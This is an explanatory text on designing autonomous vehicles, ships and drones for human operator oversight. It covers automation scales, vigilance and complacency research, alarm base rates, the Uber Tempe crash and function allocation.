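# Designing Autonomous Systems for Operator Oversight in Defence and Transport

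## What does it mean for a person to oversee an autonomous system?

Autonomous vehicles, ships and aircraft do much of their work without a person constantly steering them. People still watch over almost all of them, work out what they are doing, and step in when something goes wrong. The operator is the person responsible for this while the system runs, and may sit on board or in a control room on another continent. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have examined the job for decades in cockpits, power stations and factories.

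When the software driving one of Waymo's driverless taxis meets a situation it cannot resolve, it sends a request for guidance to a remote worker. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) gives construction zones as an example. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the software can use or reject the advice, and the workers do not continuously monitor any vehicle. On 17 February 2026, about 70 workers were on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars.

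Operators work much closer to the Watchkeeper, an uncrewed British military surveillance aircraft. In *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Lynch, Banks and colleagues describe a training flight on 13 June 2018, drawing on the official accident report. Five people sat in the ground control station at West Wales Airport. One pilot monitored the aircraft's systems and a second concentrated on the reconnaissance mission, alongside an instructor, a spare pilot and a log-keeper. Strong gusts were blowing across the runway, so the first pilot decided to land earlier than planned in case the aircraft needed several attempts. The aircraft had an accident during the landing.

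The operator's three tasks are monitoring, understanding and intervening, and the two jobs combine them very differently. The Watchkeeper crew had all three tasks at once, throughout the flight. A Waymo assistant does hardly any monitoring, since the software determines when a person looks. The assistant then has to make sense of a street scene without having watched it develop, and can intervene only by offering advice.

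*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as monitoring plus intervention. To intervene, it adds, a person needs both the understanding to recognise that something must be done and enough causal influence to do it. A good display can provide the understanding without any means of acting on it, which is why *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight as a step beyond transparency (how well a system lets its operator see what it is doing, why, and what it will do next). Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less frequent and less severe. In the least demanding form of oversight, the person takes over when the machine reaches its limits. A more demanding form requires the person to catch the machine's errors, and the most demanding requires the two together to outperform either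 alone.

Understanding usually means situation awareness, which is perceiving what matters in a situation, comprehending it, and projecting what comes next. The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), the first global rules for such vessels from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations' shipping agency, defines it by the same three parts. On the Watchkeeper flight, noticing the gusts was perception, seeing that they threatened the landing was comprehension, and expecting several attempts was projection. Only the projection gave the pilot a reason to start early. An operator who reads every instrument correctly but does not project what comes next will tend to act late.

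### Automation, autonomy and supervisory control

Automation is the field's broadest term. In *Automation*, Sheridan applies it to any use of computers and machines to perform tasks for people faster, more accurately or more efficiently than people would do them directly. Cruise control and autopilots are both examples.

Autonomy is a narrower and more contested term. In the IMO's code, equipment is autonomous if its makers have designed and verified it to determine control actions without human intervention "under specified conditions". In the car industry, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines the familiar levels of driving automation, lists "autonomous" and "self-driving" among its deprecated terms. The word is hard to apply, for example, to a robotaxi that sends questions to a person.

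Shipping has kept the word "autonomous", and Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, working from a late draft, sees a contradiction between defining ships as free of human intervention and requiring humans to oversee them. The contradiction is less serious if "autonomous" describes a function rather than the whole ship. Collision avoidance could run by itself in open water while a human master answers for the voyage and can override it, and the IMO does apply its provisions function by function. *New international framework will regulate ships* (IMO, 2026) confirms that the master keeps overall responsibility at all times, even when not on board. Friedman also questions whether any function can be completely autonomous under such rules, which is harder to answer. Perhaps none can, and "autonomous" means only that nobody has to act while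 conditions stay normal.

Overseeing an autonomous system is called supervisory control. A person sets goals for the machine, monitors it as it runs its own control loop, and intervenes when needed. Much of the early thinking about supervisory control concerned work on the seabed. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people and computers might share control of remote vehicles and their mechanical arms.

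One example is a robot arm that engineers at MIT were developing at about that time. The operator could program it to take a nut off a bolt. The arm gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. If the pull met more than a set resistance, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm let go, returned to its starting position and turned again. Otherwise the job was done. The operator supplied the plan and the threshold, and the computer used the force sensor's readings to control the motor. The operator could stop everything with a button or take control by pulling on the control stick. Even here, taking over was awkward because by the time the operator grabbed the stick, its position no longer matched the arm's. The engineers had to build in a separate transition state to remove the mismatch.

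Supervisory control also works well over long distances. The fast control loop runs inside the machine, so a slow radio link delays the operator's instructions but does not make the machine's movements unstable.

Collaborative autonomy extends the arrangement to groups in which autonomous machines work with people, and often with one another, on a shared task. In *Industry Corner*, Paul interviewed Antoine Fagette, who is responsible for product design in this area at the defence and aerospace company Thales. He thinks an autonomous system can become a "teammate", with trust that grows through joint training and deployment, and with tasks that move between people and machines as the situation changes. Thales sells such systems, and "teammate" overstates what they are, because a machine cannot be held responsible for a mistake. But tasks do shift within these teams, unlike with the seabed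 arm, so an operator has to know who currently has each job as well as what each machine is doing.

### Four scales and what they miss

Engineers and regulators describe how much a machine does by placing it on a scale. The best-known one goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's report. In the form that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, made standard, its ten levels run roughly as follows:

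1. The person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer allows a limited time for a veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only on request.
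9. The computer acts and informs the person only when its own program calls for it.
10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

A Waymo car on an ordinary street operates at about level 9. Once it requests help, no level on the scale describes the arrangement, because the person advises the computer and the computer makes the final decision. At levels 2 to 6, these roles are reversed.

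Parasuraman and colleagues saw that a single number also lumps together different kinds of work. They split a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and carrying out the decision) and gave each its own level of automation. The IMO's definition of a "control action" has the same four parts. On the Watchkeeper, sensors gathered the information and an automatic system handled the landing, but a pilot assessed the wind and chose when to land. Automation was high at both ends and low in the middle, and that profile describes the system much more fully than one number would. But the model still assumes a single human. The ground station had two pilots with different duties and an instructor behind them, and the four stages don't show which of them was supposed to notice a problem, or how many seconds they would have.

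Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing them, and that it can create new coordination work. People have long disagreed about whether scales of this kind help designers decide who should do what.

SAE International's scale for road vehicles has six levels:

| Level | Name | Who drives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | The driver |
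| 1 | Driver assistance | The driver, while the system handles steering or speed |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | The system steers and controls speed; the driver supervises throughout |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The system, with a user ready to take over on request |
| 4 | High driving automation | The system, within set conditions, with no need for a user to take over |
| 5 | Full driving automation | The system, wherever a person could drive |

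SAE International's levels of driving automation describe the role that the designers intended for the human, whatever the human actually does. SAE gives the example of a driver who neglects the road while using adaptive cruise control but still has the role of driver. A level 2 car is therefore still classed as level 2 when its driver is asleep.

Waymo's place on this scale depends on what its cars do when they need remote help, according to the legal scholar Smith in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. Nobody in the car has to drive, which points to level 4. Smith accepts that level if the car keeps moving safely while it waits for help, or reaches a minimal risk condition (a stable state, such as a safe stop). If it halts in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, level 3 is arguably the better fit. Waymo cars appeared to do this during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025,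 when requests for help piled up.

SAE International's six levels do not include the remote worker, but it defines the role separately. Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *SAE Updates Its Levels of Driving Automation* explains the difference between remote assistance, in which a person gives a vehicle information or advice, and remote driving, in which a person brakes, steers or accelerates from a distance. This distinction is less firm than it looks because, as Koopman points out in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, a car can be "in charge" of the driving task while a human still performs some of it.

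Lynch and colleagues list the IMO's four degrees of autonomy for ships. At degree one, the ship has crew on board and automated systems to support them. At degree two, it is controlled remotely with seafarers still aboard. At degree three, it is controlled remotely with nobody aboard, and at degree four, the ship's own systems make the decisions.

A crewless survey vessel with a control centre ashore is degree three. Its operator might steer it by hand, approve each manoeuvre the vessel proposes, have a short time to veto manoeuvres before they happen, or only read reports of what the vessel has already done. All these arrangements fit inside degree three, but Lynch and colleagues set out a finer scale from a European defence group that separates them. The degrees record where the people are, but what those people can still decide matters more for oversight. The definitions in the IMO's 2026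 code contain no degrees, only "modes of operation": autonomous or remotely operated, with or without persons on board.

### In, on and out of the loop

A looser vocabulary has spread well beyond engineering. A person is "in the loop" if the machine waits for a human decision before it acts, "on the loop" if it acts by itself but a person can stop it, and "out of the loop" if nobody can intervene in time. On the ten-level ladder, a person is in the loop at level 5 and on the loop at level 6.

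*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that these phrases reassure people without informing them. Part of the problem is that "loop" has two meanings. In engineering, a control loop carries information from sensors to a controller and instructions back to the motors, and a person in it affects what the system does. In an office, being kept in the loop just means being kept informed. A company can therefore say a person is in the loop when that person is only kept informed, and let the public assume they can affect what the system does. The term is ambiguous in research too, where the "out-of-the-loop problem" is a loss of awareness and skill in people who only watch automation, and it can affect even an operator who has a working stop button within reach.

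Wilson and colleagues mainly criticise software that makes decisions about people, where they see no real loop for a person to join. Their criticism applies less to robots and vehicles, because a supervisor's input can reach the machine's motors. The test they propose still applies to these machines: who is involved, what those people can see, when they can step in, and "whether their intervention has any meaningful effect". Neither "in the loop" nor "on the loop" describes the Waymo assistant well. The assistant looks "in the loop" while a request is open, but the car may discard the answer. The assistant is not clearly "on the loop" either, because they are not watching between requests.

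The worst case is a person who is held responsible for a system but lacks the means to control it. Gaube and colleagues call this an illusion of human control. In *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, da Luz calls the same problem in shipping law a capability gap, where an operator is responsible for a ship but lacks the information, time, authority or means of intervention to fulfil that responsibility.

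The IMO's code is more specific about oversight than the loop labels. Under the code, as da Luz describes it, operators should be able to understand the system's output, verify its decisions and override them, with ample time to build situation awareness first. The override for navigation should be simple, immediately available and independent of the system it overrides, all of which an inspector could check. The code is voluntary for now, and the IMO does not expect a mandatory version to take effect before January 2032.

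### Designing for a job that does not exist yet

User-centred design starts from the users' tasks and limits and revises the product through repeated tests with them. ISO 9241-210, the international standard for it, describes the process as a cycle. The team first studies the context of use, which covers who the users are, what they need to do, and their equipment and surroundings. It then writes down the users' requirements and produces a design, which can be anything from a paper sketch to a working prototype. The team evaluates the design against the requirements, preferably by watching users attempt realistic tasks. If the design falls short, the team returns to the step that needs correcting and repeats the cycle until the design meets the requirements. The IMO's code also calls for human-centred design.

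The first step is difficult with supervised autonomy because there may be no users to study. Few ships sail without crews, so few people have commanded one from shore. A designer could interview today's deck officers, but they do a different job. Lynch and colleagues expect a shore centre to employ a monitoring operator, an engineer and others, in a mix that depends on the ship and the mission. They also expect one operator eventually to watch several ships. Fagette expects new job families to appear among the users of autonomous systems, to meet needs that nobody has yet clearly defined.

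One way round this is to draw on a neighbouring field, as Lynch and colleagues do when they study a drone accident for lessons about ships. Drones have an accident record to learn from. Lynch and colleagues cite a review of 68 US military drone accidents in which unsafe acts made up 38% of the causal factors, and 53% of those acts were errors of judgement or decision. They acknowledge that the comparison has limits. Ships move slowly and in two dimensions, and their inertia means that operators must decide early, so a shore operator may have more time than a drone pilot but also more chance to lose focus on the task.

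Evaluation is the other weak point. User tests work well for common events, but the operator of a reliable system matters most in rare ones. Suppose a dangerous failure occurs at random about once in 10,000 hours of operation, and a team watches 20 operators for 40 hours each. In those 800 hours, the chance of seeing even one such failure is 1 − e^(−800/10,000), or about 8%. For a 95% chance, the team would need some 30,000 hours. A trial in which every user is comfortable and nothing goes wrong therefore mostly tests the display in routine conditions and reveals very little about oversight.

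Designers can stage rare events instead, if they think of them beforehand. Da Luz wants this done during the trial period that the IMO plans for its code, and suggests staging transfers of command between control centres, a failing data link, alarms from several ships at once, and attempts to override a system under time pressure. Da Luz argues that near misses and failed interventions may be more informative than routine voyages because they show the point at which operators can no longer use their authority.

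## Why do people miss the failures of reliable automation?

Rare failures are hard to stage in a trial and hard for an operator to catch in service. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) attributes much of the difficulty of catching them to the work that automation leaves to the operator. The paper deals mainly with process industries such as chemicals and power, but includes some examples from cockpits.

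The argument starts with a designer who thinks people are unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary set of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, mainly watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

Taking over requires skill with the controls. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new setting in a few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it oscillate. This skill fades without practice, so an expert who has spent years only monitoring may perform like a novice. People usually take over because something has already gone wrong, when the process needs more skill than usual.

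To take over from automation, operators need to know how the plant behaves. They learn this by running it and seeing the results, and classroom teaching alone is a poor substitute. They also need a picture of the plant's current state, which takes time to build. Operators of manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to step in suddenly doesn't have that time.

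Monitoring an automated system is harder than it looks. Companies install the computer because it decides faster than a person can and weighs more variables, so the person cannot check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training. The first people to monitor automated systems had learned their skills as manual operators, and she doubted that their successors would have those skills.

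In 2017 Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, argued that as designers add autonomy to a system and make it more reliable and robust, its operators' situation awareness falls and they become less likely to be able to take over when needed. She called this the automation conundrum.

More reliable automation can still be safer overall, even if operators miss a larger share of its failures. Suppose failures become ten times rarer while the operator's chance of missing one doubles, from 30% to 60%. The number of uncaught failures still drops by 80%. But the operator is now a much weaker backup, and a company that still assumes a 30% miss rate will overestimate the system's safety.

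### Four ways to miss a failure

People often use "complacency" for everything that goes wrong with monitoring. There are at least four separate mechanisms, and they have different causes.

The first reason is declining vigilance, in which people's attention fades as they watch for a rare event. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied it in the 1940s because radar operators were missing signals late in their watches. He sat people in front of a blank clock face with a pointer that moved one step every second. Twelve times in each half hour it jumped two steps, and they had to press a key. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter over the next hour and a half. Bainbridge cites Mackworth for her claim that nobody can effectively watch a nearly unchanging display for more than about half an hour. That claim is too strong, because although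 many of his watchers got worse after the first half hour, they were still catching about seven in ten double jumps at the end.

Complacency means checking a machine too seldom because it has been working well. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a PC for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the ones it missed. For some people the routine's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level, and for others it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the people with constant reliability were doing much worse than the others. They caught about a third of the failures, compared with about four-fifths for the people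 with variable reliability.

In Parasuraman and colleagues' study, participants who only had to monitor the automation caught its failures very efficiently, whatever its reliability, so boredom can't be the main explanation. Participants who had other work directed their attention where it seemed to be needed, which is usually sensible. High reliability alone may not explain the missed failures either, because the constant-reliability condition included automation that was consistently poor. Predictability seems to matter too.

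Automation bias can lead an operator to follow a machine's wrong suggestion despite contrary evidence in plain view, or to take the absence of an alert as proof that nothing is wrong. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested 80 students on a simulated flight task with fully reliable gauges. Half of them also had a computerised aid. These students missed 41% of the events that the aid failed to mention, against 3% for students with only the gauges. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, they followed it about 65% of the time. Investigators found a similar willingness to trust the machine among the Patriot missile crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

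Early research of this kind used simple systems that always gave the same output for the same input. Macnamara (2026) suggests that people may be especially susceptible when the advice comes from an AI system, because many AI systems adapt to new inputs and imitate expert judgement. People sometimes prefer information from an AI to that from a human even when the AI is less accurate.

The last mechanism is loss of skill, which happens over months or years. Stephen Casner and colleagues at NASA studied it in 2014 with 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, varying how much automation the pilots could use. Hand-flying and instrument scanning held up fairly well, even in pilots who said they seldom practised. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigational step came next and recognising instrument failures. Pilots whose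 minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these mental tasks. Bainbridge expected both manual and mental skills to fade, but these pilots' mental skills had declined more, which is a problem for any operator whose main role is to work out what has gone wrong.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

If Endsley is right, people should cope worse with a failure when the machine had been doing more of the work. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis, led by Onnasch, of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree is higher if the machine does more within one stage of a task, or if it also takes on later stages such as deciding and acting.

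The team ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1:

| Measure | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Perceived workload | −0.24 |

The workload result just missed statistical significance. The pattern was clearer in six experiments comparing automation that only informs people with automation that also chooses actions. In these, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, so the team recommended keeping people involved in choosing actions if manual recovery matters. The recommendation is reasonable, but −0.90 is weak support for it because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. Most of the 18 experiments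 also used students as participants.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested whether more automation made expert operators worse at handling failures in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. The crews worked through procedures manually or with one of three degrees of computer support. Crews with more automation handled failures no worse, and their measured situation awareness improved. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model is of little use to designers of complex systems.

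Wickens and colleagues replied that the study hadn't tested their model. A plant valve failed, while the computer support kept working. The awareness questions were about which readings mattered, and an operator can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. The study didn't measure routine performance and had only eight crews per condition, perhaps too few to detect a difference. The operators' own ratings of out-of-the-loop problems did follow the predicted pattern.

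The objection about the valve is the best of these, and it narrows the lumberjack effect to faults in the automation itself. Heavily automated support may do no harm, and may even help, when the fault lies elsewhere. On the road, the model predicts trouble when the automation fails to recognise a pedestrian, but not when a tyre bursts. More broadly, Jamieson and Skraaning think that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that nobody can therefore deduce performance in a control room from laboratory averages. Wickens and colleagues themselves say that how far the model applies in real workplaces is an open issue.

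The effect may also vary between people and from moment to moment. In *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (2022), people got worse at taking over as their trust rose above their own usual level, but only if their trust was average or high to begin with. Workload had no effect.

### What an alarm teaches its operator

Designers add alarms because people are poor at watching for rare events. Bainbridge thought alarms essential for improbable events that need a quick response, "if necessary even alarms on alarms". But when failures are rare, most warnings from even an accurate alarm are false.

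Suppose a failure occurs in 1 case in 10,000. The alarm has a 99% hit rate, so it sounds in 99% of failures, and a 1% false alarm rate, so it also sounds in 1% of normal cases. In a million cases, the results are:

| | Alarm | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Normal | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about 1 in 102. An operator who hears one alarm per shift will hear a real one about once every 100 shifts. The operator will learn from experience to finish other work before looking, to silence the alarm, or perhaps to disconnect it, and almost every time nothing bad will happen.

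Operators also learn to rely on the alarm's silence. When the alarm is quiet, there is a failure in only about one in 990,000 cases, so an operator who never checks the instruments during these periods will almost always avoid any consequences. When the alarm does miss a failure, that operator won't be looking at the instruments.

Raising the hit rate to 100% would only increase the share of real alarms from 0.98% to 0.99%. To make half of them real, the designer would have to cut the false alarm rate a hundredfold, to about 0.01%. The easy way to do this is to make the alarm less sensitive, but it would then miss more failures. The original alarm is still useful. When it sounds, the probability of a failure is about 100 times higher than it was before, which justifies a quick check but not emergency braking.

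### The Tempe crash

Uber's self-driving test cars sometimes detected hazards that did not exist. To stop the cars braking hard for no reason, Uber's engineers added a one-second delay before emergency braking and relied on the safety driver to deal with real hazards. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

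| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts no conflict | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Labels her a bicycle; still predicts no conflict | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Labels her "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
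| 1.2 | Recognises an imminent collision; begins the one-second delay without an alert | Looking down |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer |

The driver streamed a television show on a phone throughout the trip, against company rules, and looked down for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads. One look lasted 26.5 seconds, a lap before the crash and on the same stretch of road. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash. It named the failure to monitor as the probable cause and described the long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency.

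The complacency explanation is only partly convincing. The people in the 1993 experiments neglected the monitoring because they had other assigned work, while this driver chose to watch television. But a driver can only do that for long in a car that rarely needs help, and this driver had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. About 19 minutes before the crash, the software sounded an alert as it disengaged, and the driver took control three seconds later. So the driver could respond to an alert, but this time none came until 0.2 seconds before impact. Even an alert 1.2 seconds before impact, when the software first recognised the danger, would probably have been too late.

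Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not tell that she was steadily crossing the road. It also had no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its drivers to expect them. When the delay ended, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision entirely, not if it could only reduce the force of the impact.

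Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes could receive conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the system might avoid fewer collisions in practice, but a British test centre got broadly similar results on a closed course with a crash dummy.

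Supervision was weak too. Until the autumn of 2017, each car had carried a second employee, who recorded unusual events and helped watch the road. Uber then removed that employee and had the driver record events on a simpler tablet, which let it run more cars. A camera already faced the driver, but supervisors seldom reviewed its footage. Their occasional checks had caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule in under a year, so the company knew the problem wasn't limited to one person. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's videos. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, and its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management.

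Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. This division of responsibility is a poor guide to prevention, because a replacement driver would have been alone in the same car, with the same one-second delay and almost no chance of being checked.

### Testing the remedies

After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car, kept the Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay. It reported no increase in false alarms, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. It also installed cameras that monitored the driver's gaze. If the driver looked away for several seconds, the system alerted the driver at once and sent a report to a supervisor.

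This kind of attention monitoring would very probably have caught the Tempe driver long before the crash, but it is less clear how much it helps with subtler lapses. Vasta and Biondi (2025) point out in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that studies of partly automated cars disagree even about the basic effects. Some found that drivers looked away from the road much more with the automation on, while others did not, and results for mental workload are similarly mixed.

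Drivers also adapt to being monitored. In a study published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 2024, 14 people drove more than 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot and set off 3,858 attention warnings. They usually responded within about three seconds, before the warnings escalated. This shows that warnings change behaviour, but a driver can learn to stop them without paying much more attention to traffic. Cameras can't detect all inattention either, because a reader's eyes may stay on the page while their mind wanders. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* compares operators who have lost track of their automation with readers whose minds wander and who take in less of the text.

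Periodic manual control addresses complacency and loss of skill more directly. Bainbridge suggested a short spell of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impractical. In a 1996 experiment, Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy handed the monitoring task back to people for ten minutes in the middle of a session. The participants were then better at catching the automation's failures, but this laboratory experiment gives little evidence of how long the benefit lasts. The NASA results also suggest that pilots need to practise navigating and diagnosing faults as well as handling the controls. Simulators can provide this practice, but they can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated, so training also has to include general strategies for unfamiliar problems.

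Adaptive automation shifts tasks between person and machine during operation, according to the operator's workload, performance or mental state. One version takes over tasks when the operator is overloaded and returns them when things are quiet, so that the operator gets help but stays in practice. But the extra automation can reduce the operator's awareness just as the situation becomes difficult. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction*, a review of adaptive interfaces, describes an experiment in which people performed better with an automatically proposed route but had significantly less situation awareness than when they chose the route themselves.

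Many designs use workload to trigger the change, but in the 2022 study poorer takeovers were associated with a rise in trust, not workload. A system that waits for signs of overload could therefore miss a relaxed operator who trusts it too much. Every handover also places demands on people, who, as Bainbridge noted, need time to switch between monitoring and controlling and must know which tasks the computer currently has. For now, the case for adaptive automation is stronger in the laboratory than on the road.

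People miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, participants searching images missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Adding test targets should therefore help by making targets more common. Airport security systems, for example, insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans and then tell screeners whether they caught them.

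Seeded events also let a company measure its operators' performance. If operators catch all 60 independent test events, the company can be about 95% confident that they miss fewer than 5% of events of that kind.

Bainbridge warned against seeding failures by making the computer itself fail more often. The operator would stop trusting it, and might make every decision themselves while also having to check the computer's. She cited a study in which computer help made performance worse for this reason. Variable reliability improved monitoring in the 1993 experiments, but nobody should make a car's braking unreliable to keep its driver alert. A simulated incident on a remote operator's screen is much safer, as long as the operator treats it as real and does not later mistake a real emergency for a drill.

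## How should work be divided between operator and machine?

Function allocation is deciding which parts of a task the person does, which the machine does, and which they share. Many designers have started from a list that a team led by the American psychologist Paul Fitts published in 1951, in a report on air navigation and traffic control. Frizell and Weir (2024), in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, reprint it for designers of highly automated warships. In shortened form it reads:

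| People are better at | Machines are better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Reacting fast, and applying force with precision |
| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising | Holding information briefly, then erasing it |
| Remembering a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deduction and calculation |
| Reasoning from particular cases to general rules | Doing many things at once |
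| Exercising judgement | |

A designer who follows the list assigns each function of a new system to the operator or the machine, whichever does it better. On a ship, the autopilot would hold a steady course, and a person would decide what an odd light on the horizon means.

Frizell and Weir find the list remarkably relevant today, but parts of the left-hand column seem out of date. Computers are now obviously good at long-term storage, and *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) notes that machines had already reached or come close to human performance on some narrow image-recognition tasks. The entries on improvising and judgement are harder to dismiss because they concern situations that nobody planned for.

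Even a fully updated list would need performance data to support it. In 1985, a researcher named Price warned that allocation methods assumed designers could look up how well people perform each function under the exact conditions of a system that nobody had built yet. He wrote that such data did not exist and probably never would. Jamieson and Skraaning, who cite his warning in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, think he has turned out to be right.

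### How automation changes the remaining work

Dekker and Woods (2002) make a more basic objection in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* (MABA-MABA is short for "men are better at, machines are better at"). People who use the list to divide work treat automation as substitution, as if a machine could take over one function without changing the others. Dekker and Woods argue that automation transforms the work, so people have to adapt their skills and routines to it. They would replace the question of what people and machines should each do with "How do we make them get along together?"

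Suppose a designer gives a boat's steering to an autopilot. When steering by hand, the helmsman could feel a current pushing the boat sideways or weed caught on the rudder. Now the helmsman has to get this information from a display, if the display shows it. The helmsman also has new jobs, such as entering the course, checking the autopilot's mode, and noticing when the rudder is nearing its limit. The designer could not have compared people and machines on these jobs beforehand, because introducing the autopilot created them.

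The most common new job is monitoring, which people do badly for the reasons Bainbridge and later researchers gave. The 1951 report anticipated several of these difficulties, but people cite its list much more often than they read the report.

The division of work also affects what the operator will be able to do in a few years. Designers usually judge it by its present effect on performance, safety, workload and situation awareness. *The generative paradox* (2026) proposes also counting the human skill that the division builds or erodes, and calls this "developmental function allocation". By this standard, a designer could be right to leave some navigation to a ship's officers even if the computer navigates slightly better. The designer would then have to weigh a small, regular loss of performance against a skill that might matter once in several years, and it isn't obvious how.

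### The dispute over levels of automation

Unlike a two-column list, a scale of automation at least allows the operator and machine to share a task. A designer can compare, for example, the likely effects on the operator of a machine that only recommends a manoeuvre and one that acts unless the operator vetoes it.

David Kaber, an engineer who helped develop one such scale, defended this use in a 2018 journal article. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* summarises it alongside replies from other specialists. Kaber conceded that experiments on levels had given conflicting results. He wanted to fix this by making the levels more detailed, with descriptions of how people perform at each one in normal and abnormal conditions. He also argued that levels are handy, that the car industry's adoption of them shows they are useful, and that designers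 shouldn't discard them without a replacement.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that more detail would help. They reviewed the 18 experiments in Onnasch's meta-analysis and picked out the four whose participants were not students. The correlation between degree of automation and routine performance was +1 in one experiment, −0.82 in another and zero in the other two. These figures suggest that a designer can't rely on the laboratory average. They don't show that automation does the opposite of what the model predicts, because a rank correlation can easily be close to +1 or −1 when each experiment has so few conditions.

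Practitioners have had trouble with levels too. Several airlines wrote policies that defined the levels of cockpit automation as a strict hierarchy, then dropped them after some experience. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off independently, and the combinations don't fit a single ranking from less to more automated. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked the audience whether anyone had found levels useful, and nobody said yes.

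*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) argues that designers should start from how people and machines depend on each other, which a level of autonomy barely describes. This objection would hold even if the experiments agreed. For example, a robot may be able to drive itself but be unable to tell whether the rocks ahead are passable. A person who answers that question is taking part in the robot's perception, while the robot does everything else. Calling the robot "mostly autonomous" leaves out this exchange, the only point at which the two need to communicate.

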